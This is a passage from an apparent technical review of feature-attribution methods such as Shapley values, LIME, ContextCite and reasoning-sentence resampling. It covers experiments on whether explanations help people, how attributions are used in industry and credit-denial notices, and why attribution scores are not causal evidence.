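In practice, sampling error may lower SHAP's $R^2$ further. The low $R^2$ values are good evidence against using Shapley values to predict a model's output when half a text is missing, but weaker evidence against using them to divide the difference between its outputs on the full and empty contexts.

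In a test that doesn't depend on random maskings in the same way, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replaced ContextCite's equal weights with those of KernelSHAP and then deleted the top-scoring sentences from the full context. The sentences that scored highest under equal weights were more influential, especially when there were few runs.

### Tokens or sentences?

A long sentence may contain several names, dates and figures, only one of which the response uses. The main argument for methods such as TokenShapley is that token scores can identify the one the response used. According to Trinh and colleagues, this 2025 method combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar internal representations in the model, instead of using the response's probability.

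Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on individual words from DROP. It still matched or beat the alternatives, but it predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately than it had with sentences. They suggest that a response may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

In one example of the difficulty, a model had said that nobody scored in the third quarter of a football game. The word with the highest score, 14.1, came from a passage about a scoreless third quarter, but the word with the second-highest score, 7.1, came from a passage about a scoreless first quarter. The second word may have scored so high because random deletions often removed the word "first" and left a passage that could be about any quarter.

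TokenShapley did poorly in most of the removal tests that Trinh and colleagues ran. For Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, its scores correlated at 0.12 with the effects of random deletions, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite. But these tests scored whole segments of the context, so TokenShapley got no credit for scoring individual tokens. They also measured changes in probability, which ContextCite, unlike TokenShapley, is designed to predict. When the measure was whether the model answered correctly, TokenShapley did slightly better than ContextCite in some settings and much worse in others.

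Sentences are therefore the better default for finding where a response came from. An analyst who needs more detail can find the important sentence and then score its words with the rest of the context intact. Those scores show which words matter within that sentence, but are still low for words that are easy to guess.

### When the model already knows the answer

A sentence can state the answer and still get a score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh and colleagues give an example from the documentation for pandas, a programming library. A passage correctly states that a function is available in version 1, but removing the passage changes little because the model had already learned this.

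They fine-tuned (further trained) three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They took 1,987 multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark and gave each one a context of six passages, three from the training collection and three from texts the models had not seen. They compared the scores from four methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TokenShapley, before and after fine-tuning.

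The rankings changed a great deal, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so some of the methods were barely above chance.

Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because they want a passage that supports the correct answer to score high whether or not the model already knows the fact. But the scores measure what the passage adds for this particular model, so a lower score is correct if fine-tuning has already taught the model the fact.

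Suppose either the passage or the stored knowledge alone is enough for a correct answer, as in the "debt or missed payments" model. With these two as the players, leave-one-out gives the passage zero, while the Shapley value gives it 1/2. The Shapley value is closer to what Trinh and colleagues want, but computing it requires a version of the model without the knowledge. They had one because they did the fine-tuning themselves, but an ordinary user doesn't.

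Another experiment tested whether the scores could identify passages from the training collection, using only questions that the model could answer without any context after fine-tuning but not before. All the methods were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. This isn't surprising, since the main sign of a training passage was a low score, and a passage can also score low because it is irrelevant or because another passage repeats it.

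Running the model without the context can partly explain low scores. If the original response stays just as probable, the model could produce it without the context, and low scores don't show whether a passage supports the response. If the probability falls sharply but every passage has a low score, the passages are more likely to be redundant.

A response can also depend on the context indirectly. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The context may get no attribution for the second statement, because the model can calculate his age from the first.

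### Sentences in a model's own reasoning

Some models write out many steps of reasoning before they answer, and each step then becomes part of the input for the next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score the sentences in this reasoning. Deleting a sentence would leave a gap in the argument, so they have the model write a different one:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the final answers.
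2. Keep only the reasoning before the sentence and again let the model finish 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence at that point.
3. Discard the continuations in which the new sentence has nearly the same meaning as the original.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

If answer $a$ has probability $p(a)$ with the original sentence and $p'(a)$ with a different one, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions:

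$$\sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the answer 20, at four binary digits for each of the five original digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Suppose that after a sentence about checking the leading digit, the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations and 20 in the rest, while a different sentence gives 50% for each. The score is then

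$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}\approx0.22.$$

A sentence that led to the answer 20 in 80% of continuations would get the same score, so the score doesn't show whether the sentence helped.

Resampling measures how much the final answer depends on the model writing a particular sentence rather than another it might have written at the same point. This includes the effects of everything the model writes afterwards. As in the conditional rule, the replacements are realistic given what came before. But the method tests each sentence only after the sentences that actually preceded it, so the scores aren't Shapley values and don't add up to a total.

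Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with an older method that interrupts the model before and after a sentence and forces it to answer immediately. The older method gave the highest scores to sentences that carry out calculations, while resampling gave higher scores to sentences that make a plan or express doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait". These results are compatible because a calculation may be necessary for the answer, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will probably do the calculation even if its next sentence is different.

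The main experiment used one model with 14 billion parameters and ten mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The model solved each of these problems 25% to 75% of the time. They were chosen because sentences can't change the answer much if the model is almost always right or wrong, so the results may not apply to easy problems. Two other measures, based on attention between sentences, correlated only weakly with resampling, at about 0.2 on average (rank correlation). Resampling also takes a lot of computation, since the solutions averaged 144 sentences and scoring every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per solution.

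The model can also bring back an idea after the analyst has replaced it. This is the redundancy problem again, except that the model writes the second copy after the first is gone. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls the number of replacements needed to keep an idea from returning its resilience, and proposes a score that counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears. A calculation with a low score under ordinary resampling may be unnecessary, or so important to the solution that the model keeps returning to it. Comparing the ordinary score with the proposed one can help distinguish these cases.

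## Experiments with people who use attributions

An experiment on explanations can measure whether people predict the model's output better, make better decisions, trust the model more or notice more of its errors. Some of these outcomes can improve while others get worse. Suppose a loan model classifies 80 of 100 applicants correctly, and a bank employee working alone classifies 70 correctly. If an explanation leads the employee to accept every prediction, correct decisions rise to 80 and trust rises too, but the employee catches none of the model's 20 errors.

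The experiment must also compare people who see the prediction and the explanation with people who see only the prediction. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) that a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues lacked this comparison. In that study, five anaesthetists used surgery records to judge the risk of low blood oxygen, either unaided or with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. They did better with the model, but the predictions alone could account for the whole improvement.

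### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

Participants did two tasks. In the first, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the second, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

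Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census records. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost afterwards, with both tasks combined.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (an if-then rule) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (steps to an input with the opposite output) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
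| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's effect on census records was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by task instead, prototypes also had a significant effect, raising accuracy by 9.5 points on altered inputs. But the two groupings involve 20 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance if no explanation worked.

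No participants repeated the tasks without explanations, so practice may also have helped. Participants in the other four conditions gained 3 points on average on census records, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of practice. Those who used LIME gained about 8 points more.

In one example of how LIME could fail on text, the model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive but switched to negative after three words changed. LIME had given those words weights below 0.04, against a base value of 0.91, so a reader had no reason to expect the switch. The text and census results probably also differ because every census record has the same columns. What a participant learns about education from one person helps with the next, whereas most words in one review don't appear in another.

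Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME had the highest average rating for both kinds of data, although it clearly helped with only one. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For reviews, the estimated effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 was between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a modest relationship remains possible.

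The study didn't include SHAP, and it leaves open whether people who can predict a model's output make better decisions with the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting a model's output did not indicate how well explanations would help with a real task.

### Reviewing payments for fraud

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations in real fraud reviews. An online retailer used a tree model to score payments for fraud, and analysts reviewed the payments the model was uncertain about. Three professional analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 payments each with explanations from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees. Each explanation listed the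 six features with the largest scores.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, using 500 payments per condition that the analysts had not seen before. They added two placebo conditions, one with explanations that listed random features and one with explanations that listed irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
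|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

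In the first experiment, seeing the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. The later paper calls this recovery statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone.

Jesus and colleagues selected payments so that half were fraudulent, although the real share among reviewed payments was 15%. Analysts used to the real share would probably approve too many payments in a balanced sample, and in this 2021 experiment they caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds. In the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real share and let analysts pass a payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work.

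Because 15% of the payments were fraudulent, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, so Amarasinghe and colleagues measured lost revenue. They assumed that approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, and that rejecting an honest one costs 0.8 times its value, because the shop has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. If honest and fraudulent payments have the same average value, approving everything loses about 13% of the possible revenue, which is worse than any result in the table.

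The score now raised accuracy by 5.6 points and saved 28 seconds per payment, with no significant change in lost revenue. About 22 of those seconds came from passing on fewer payments. The share passed on fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and the researchers counted each one as ten extra minutes.

Explanations did not significantly change lost revenue, accuracy or the share of payments passed on, compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds respectively. Yet analysts said they were sure of 33% of their decisions with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. The increase to 27% with SHAP was not significant. Analysts trusted the placebo explanations less, but their decisions with them were about as good.

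The two experiments differ in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference reversed the conclusion. But the apparent benefit of explanations in 2021 depended on people's very low accuracy (51%) when they saw the score alone. In 2022 the score improved accuracy, so there was no similar loss for explanations to offset.

The second experiment has weaknesses too. All three analysts saw the conditions in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. They may have learned to skip explanations as they went, which would make SHAP look slower to use than it is. One analyst said in an interview that ignoring explanations that didn't make sense had made the work faster.

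The results don't rule out harm, either. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone but only 38% to 41% with the real explanations. That gap would matter to a company if it were real, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so it could be due to chance. The experiment also covered only payments about which the model was uncertain, where explanations may be least helpful.

### When doctors follow the advice

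Many medical studies measure whether doctors accept advice, which is easier to establish than whether they were right to accept it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made decisions about short case descriptions before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical terms.

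Doctors accepted the advice most readily when it included the clinical explanation. Acceptance also rose with their ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability. Because the clinical explanation was added to the SHAP plot, the result suggests that the plot alone lacked something doctors wanted. It doesn't show how well the clinical explanation would work without the plot.

Greater acceptance of advice does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends four, and the surgeon settles on three. The surgeon has moved halfway towards the advice, regardless of how much blood the patient needs. A more persuasive explanation would improve the decision if the patient needs four units but make it worse if the patient needs two.

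*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) found that physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when they received advice from an AI with the relevant area marked on the X-ray. Non-specialists in the task benefited most. However, all the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians follow it would have raised their accuracy. The experiment can't show whether the marks would have helped them reject bad advice.

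There is little evidence on whether explanations protect users from bad advice, and it is discouraging. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an earlier study of psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. In the paper's own experiment, showing doctors the most important features along with the recommendation did not make them follow the AI significantly more closely than showing the recommendation alone. Several participants said the listed features made no physiological sense. That reaction could be useful if it led doctors to question a bad recommendation, but a measure of adherence would show only that the explanation had failed to persuade them.

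Doctors' reported trust may also differ from their behavior. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in AI advice with feature contributions than in the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat, but they were more likely to agree with the AI.

An August 2026 report by DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes a newer study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and members of the public were asked to diagnose skin lesions. According to the report, adding explanations to an AI's prediction could do more harm than good in some situations, possibly because the explanations were too persuasive. The explanations included text written by a language model, which may persuade people in ways that a bar chart of SHAP values doesn't.

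In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP plots, and many said that the scores fitted their clinical experience. One was pleased that the most important feature was the blood marker they would have guessed. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was, though a brief explanation generally cleared up such confusion. Agreement with experience is a reasonable check on a model, but doctors who value it may like an explanation less when it reveals something unexpected, such as a fault in the model.

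### Data scientists and SHAP plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined how critically people who build models read the scores. One study observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company, and another surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Both studies compared SHAP plots of a boosted tree model with plots of a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate function of each feature, so an analyst can plot each feature's effect directly.

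For the observation, Kaur and colleagues planted faults in census data on income. Five participants used SHAP and six used the GAM. They answered questions designed to lead them to six common problems, and noticed an average of 2.5 of them.

One planted fault concerned missing ages. For 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, the researchers replaced the age with 38, the average. The model consequently predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and the plots showed this correctly. Only four of the 11 participants became suspicious. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, found the same pattern and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test used the same faulty data, so it could only confirm that the model had learned what was in them.

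Another fault was that two columns recorded the same education level, like the debt listed in both dollars and euros. Only three participants noticed, and an analyst who misses such duplication won't know to group the columns.

Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One SHAP user said they hadn't fully grasped what the values were but assumed there was a reason for showing them.

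In the survey, respondents saw prepared plots instead of working with the data. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, as they should. But they were no more likely to voice suspicion about the data, model or tool, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all conditions, about two thirds of respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

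Only 5.6% of Kaur and colleagues' respondents could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a plot of a single prediction, and another 16.4% gave a partly correct description. More than half didn't understand it at all, and many of them confused the scores with the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, so they don't measure how many people misread SHAP. On multiple-choice questions, SHAP users read the plots less accurately than GAM users and reported more mental effort.

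Respondents with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Understanding the scores may make people more cautious, though experienced people may be more cautious anyway. Data scientists missed problems while using SHAP, but neither study included people who worked without any tool, so neither could test whether SHAP caused them to miss more.

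### Do people understand groups better?

Fewer, larger units seem easier to read than thousands of pixels or tokens, but there is little evidence from readers. The results for car insurance groups, Sum-of-Parts and sentence scores don't measure what readers learn about a model.

Some newer systems name image regions. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) generates a list of visual concepts for each class, such as "yellow beak", and locates each one in the photograph. It then blanks out each concept's region and measures the relative fall in the predicted probability of the class. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the concept gets a weight of 0.25. This is leave-one-out applied to a named group of pixels. The final map combines these weights with scores for where each concept appears and how much it matters there.

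Elisha and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing pixel and concept methods on several criteria, including human interpretability. But their procedure for choosing concepts could hide some of a classifier's faults, because it keeps concepts that appear often and together cover the object, and so tends to exclude the background. If a classifier recognised a bird by the branch it sat on, a map of beaks and feathers would be easy to read but would omit the main reason for the prediction. A pixel map could highlight the branch, though it is harder to read.

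Named regions can also confuse people. *LLEXICORP* (2025) collected ratings of concept explanations for image networks and found that participants agreed only 61% of the time that the highlighted areas were right. When they accepted both the visual pattern and its location, they found the explanation useful 89% of the time. These ratings suggest that a concept's name helps little unless people can see the concept in the image, but they don't show whether people understand the network better with concept explanations than with a pixel map.

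For text, whether grouping tokens into sentences helps may depend on the task. Someone checking where a language model found a fact can read one highlighted sentence more easily than 30 coloured tokens. Someone trying to predict the model's behaviour on other texts may learn less from sentence scores, because an exact sentence is even less likely to appear again than a word. If LIME helped with census records because the same columns recur, larger text units could make prediction harder.

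A direct test of grouping could use a placebo, as the fraud study did. Some participants would see pixel scores, some would see the same scores added up by region, and some would see random scores for the regions. All of them would then predict what the model does when part of the image is removed. If participants who saw the real region scores predicted best, the benefit would come from the information in those scores and not just from a simpler display.

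## How attributions are used in practice

Most of what researchers know about everyday use comes from interviews. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams didn't yet use explanations. The rest described what their organisations had tried or deployed. Attributions were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values the most common kind of attribution.

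Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in AI. These organisations were probably more interested in explanations than the average company, so the interviews are better evidence of what people did with attributions around 2019 than of how many people used them.

### Engineers and customers

The main users of attributions were the engineers who had built the models. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether a shift in the incoming data would matter. One company could measure how much each feature had drifted since training but couldn't tell which of the drifting features had much influence on the model.

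Engineers at a company that analysed video of drivers used saliency maps for this kind of debugging. They checked that a smile detector responded to the mouth. They found that a detector for raised cheeks, trained on the same dataset with different labels, also responded to the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The maps were useful because the engineers already knew which part of the face each detector should respond to.

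The company couldn't do the same for 100 million frames at once. Averaging saliency maps over frames is meaningless because the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. To detect drowsiness, the company instead trained a separate network for each sign of it, such as closed eyes or yawning, and passed the results to a simple model. The final prediction depended on a few named features rather than thousands of pixels, although the networks that detected those features were as hard to interpret as before.

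Loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators also saw attributions. In all three cases, the organisations judged the explanations by completeness, which is a weak check because exact Shapley values always satisfy it.

People affected by a model's decisions rarely saw the attribution scores. One company supplied Shapley values to banks for their credit models. Before launch, risk analysts checked that the model relied on the features a person would use, and customer support staff could consult the scores when someone asked about a decision. Applicants didn't see the scores, though the company hoped to change that.

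The company divided each score by the sum of the scores' absolute values and reported the result as a signed percentage. In the first loan example, the scores were 15 points for missed payments, 10 for debt and −3 for income. Their absolute values add up to 28, so missed payments would account for 54% "of the decision". An applicant with scores of 1.5, 1 and −0.3 would get the same percentages, even though their risk is only 2.2 points above average and the first applicant's is 22 points above.

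Bhatt and colleagues give several reasons why organisations kept explanations internal. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could have leaked private data. Explanations also often differed from what experts in the field believed, and organisations generally treated the experts' view as correct. The credit company preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's results didn't fit human intuition. An organisation that judges methods by whether their results fit intuition may reject one for correctly showing that the model does something strange.

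### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

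The team turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method gives the loan applicant 9 for income, 7 for missed payments and 6 for debt, and another gives −5, 3 and 8. Ranking features by the size of their scores and taking the top two from each method gives these results:

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top features that both methods list | 1/2 |
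| Rank agreement | share that both list in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share that both list with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | correlation between the rankings of all chosen features | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs that both put in the same order | 1/3 |

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. They increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so sampling noise explains little of what they found. One test used a neural network and records of criminal defendants with seven features each. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.

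Feature agreement can be high by chance. Two random lists of five features out of seven share 71% of their entries on average, which is close to the 75% threshold below which the team counted disagreement as non-trivial. Rank agreement, however, can be zero even when two rankings are similar. If two methods rank 11 words in the same order, except that one puts the other's first word last, no word has the same position in both rankings and the rank agreement is zero. The team found slightly less disagreement with less strict versions of the measures.

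Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because either is wrong. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first two measure how fast the output changes, while the other two compare the input with a baseline. In the earlier linear model that adds 3 points for each missed payment, an applicant with none correctly gets a gradient of +3 and a Shapley value of −3.

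One interviewee saw two explanations of a loan refusal that gave bankruptcy opposite signs, and concluded that only one of them was compatible with trusting the model. That conclusion would follow only if the methods behind both explanations measured the same thing.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. The two pairs differ in method as well as in unit, so these results don't show how much of the difference is due to grouping.

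In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. The most common reasons, none of which involved checking an explanation against the model, were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that one explanation fitted their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data (23%).

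Krishna and colleagues also asked how people resolved such conflicts at work. Of the 14 people who said they encountered disagreement, 12 (the 86% reported in the paper) used personal rules of thumb or had no clear method. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. That would be an improvement, but it requires choosing a measure, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that users are unsure how to proceed because so many measures are available.

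### From a score to a reason for refusal

Lenders that use attribution scores to explain a refusal must put them into words, because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give the applicant specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons and rules out answers such as "you did not reach our qualifying score" (BankersOnline, *Reg B Adverse Action*). The rule's wording doesn't require Shapley values or any other attribution method.

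The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, issued a circular on these notices in 2023. The circular quotes a requirement that reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (reproduced in Justia, 2024). Marginal scores fit this requirement better than conditional scores, because conditional scores could lead a lender to name a factor that its model never considered.

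Several columns in a credit file often amount to one reason, and the lender must decide whether to merge them before or after picking the highest scores. Suppose the scores are 5 points for credit utilisation, 4 for card balance, 3.5 for income and 3 for recent applications, and the notice to the applicant has room for two reasons. If the lender picks the two highest scores and then merges them, the applicant receives only one reason, heavy use of credit cards. If the lender merges first, card use gets 9 points and income comes second, so the applicant receives both reasons. Merging too many columns can also leave the applicant with a reason, such as "credit history", that may not be specific enough.

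The baseline matters as well. Take a bank whose model starts at 21% and adds 2 points for each missed payment and half a point for each $1,000 of debt, then subtracts 0.4 points for each $1,000 of income. It refuses anyone above 17.5%. An applicant with five missed payments, $30,000 of debt and an income of $40,000 has a predicted risk of 30%. The table compares this applicant with the average member of three groups:

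| Baseline | Missed payments | Debt | Income | Baseline risk | Score: missed payments | Score: debt | Score: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | $20,000 | $60,000 | 8% | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Approved applicants | 0.25 | $19,000 | $65,000 | 5% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Narrowly approved applicants | 1 | $22,000 | $45,000 | 16% | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The top two reasons, in order, are missed payments and income in the first row, income and missed payments in the second, and missed payments and debt in the third. All three sets of scores describe the same model correctly. Comparing the applicant with everyone is an odd way to explain a refusal, because that group includes people the bank also refused. Comparing the applicant with people who were narrowly approved comes closest to showing what separated this applicant from approval, but a lender may have few such people in its records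 and must decide what counts as narrowly approved.

Retraining can change the main reason too, as the simulation with five kinds of income showed.

According to the 2023 circular, these notices should help people understand a decision and improve their credit. The example shows that one list of reasons may not do both. With a perfect payment record, this applicant's predicted risk would fall by only 10 percentage points, to 20%, and the bank would still refuse. Either an income of $71,250 or debt of $5,000 would be enough for the applicant to qualify, with no other change.

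Statements of this second kind, which describe a change that would reverse the decision, are called counterfactual explanations. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations liked them because customers could understand them easily. The bank still has to choose, however, whether to tell this applicant about the income, the debt or some combination. *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports high levels of disagreement between methods that generate them, and warns that a dishonest user could pick an explanation that includes or leaves out a particular feature.

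### The current rules

The CFPB's guidance on complex models has changed, but the underlying rule still applies. The agency's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms. After the second circular, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) summarised the agency's position that lenders owe applicants the same notice whatever technology they use, even if they don't understand their own model well enough to comply.

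The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal probably changed the legal duty very little. The 2023 circular quoted existing wording about factors "actually considered or scored". In *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (CU Times, 2022), a credit union trade body said the first circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B.

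The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggests that lenders document how their policies follow the rule itself instead of the withdrawn commentary. It adds that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue, and that courts and state regulators may already have adopted some of the withdrawn positions.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people affected by automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This phrase doesn't specify an explanation method. A list of Shapley values might contribute to such an explanation, but most people would learn very little about the model's logic from it if either the baseline or a description of what the model predicts were missing.

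### Auditing how a model treats groups

Some researchers want to use attributions to check decisions for discrimination. Ferrara (2026), in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can approve men and women at equal rates while treating them differently. For example, one feature might raise women's scores by 5 points and another might lower them by 5. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict a person's sex from the Shapley values alone, and argues that if this model does better than chance, the first model treats the two groups differently.

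This would detect the example, but it would also flag many models that apply the same formula to everybody. The marginal scores of a linear model reveal the feature values, so if women in the data have lower incomes on average, the second model can predict who is a woman from the income scores. Ferrara deliberately counts such indirect dependence as unequal treatment. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender applies a different rule to women needs another test.

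### From "the model used it" to "it causes it"

A statement about a model can easily turn into a statement about causes. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the gap between a classifier's results for men and women among its features. From census income data, it concludes that age, working hours and marital status "generate gender unfairness".

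As a description of the classifier, this can be accurate. But their introduction goes a step further and says that reducing the role of a feature with a positive share will reduce the gap. That doesn't follow from the share. Suppose a classifier's approval rates for men and women differ by 10 points when it uses only working hours, by 12 when it uses only marital status, and by 8 when it uses both. The Shapley values are

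$$\phi_{\text{hours}}=\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(8-12)=3,\qquad \phi_{\text{marital}}=\tfrac12(12)+\tfrac12(8-10)=5.$$

Working hours have a positive share of the gap, but dropping them would widen it from 8 points to 12.

Concluding that working hours cause the difference in real incomes is a larger step, because the classifier learns only which features go together with high incomes. Suppose there are two equally common occupations. In the first, everyone works 50 hours a week and 80% earn more than $50,000. In the second, everyone works 35 hours and 20% earn more than $50,000. Pay depends only on the occupation, which the data don't record.

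A model given the working hours would predict 80% for people who work 50 hours and 20% for those who work 35. The average prediction is 50%, so a person who works 50 hours gets an attribution of +30 points for hours. The model uses no other feature, so every complete method would give the same score with this baseline, and the score would be exactly right. But if someone in the second occupation started working 50 hours, the model's prediction would rise to 80% while the person's real chance stayed at 20%.

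The cheek-raise detector likewise inferred cheek raises from changes in the mouth that usually accompany them. People know enough about faces not to conclude from its saliency map that the mouth raises the cheeks. In studies of income or disease, the researcher often doesn't know the mechanism in advance, so a causal reading of the scores can seem plausible.

In the income example, the researcher would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of people whose hours changed while they stayed in the same occupation. More accurate Shapley values wouldn't help, and neither would a more accurate model, since this one already makes the best predictions possible from the hours.
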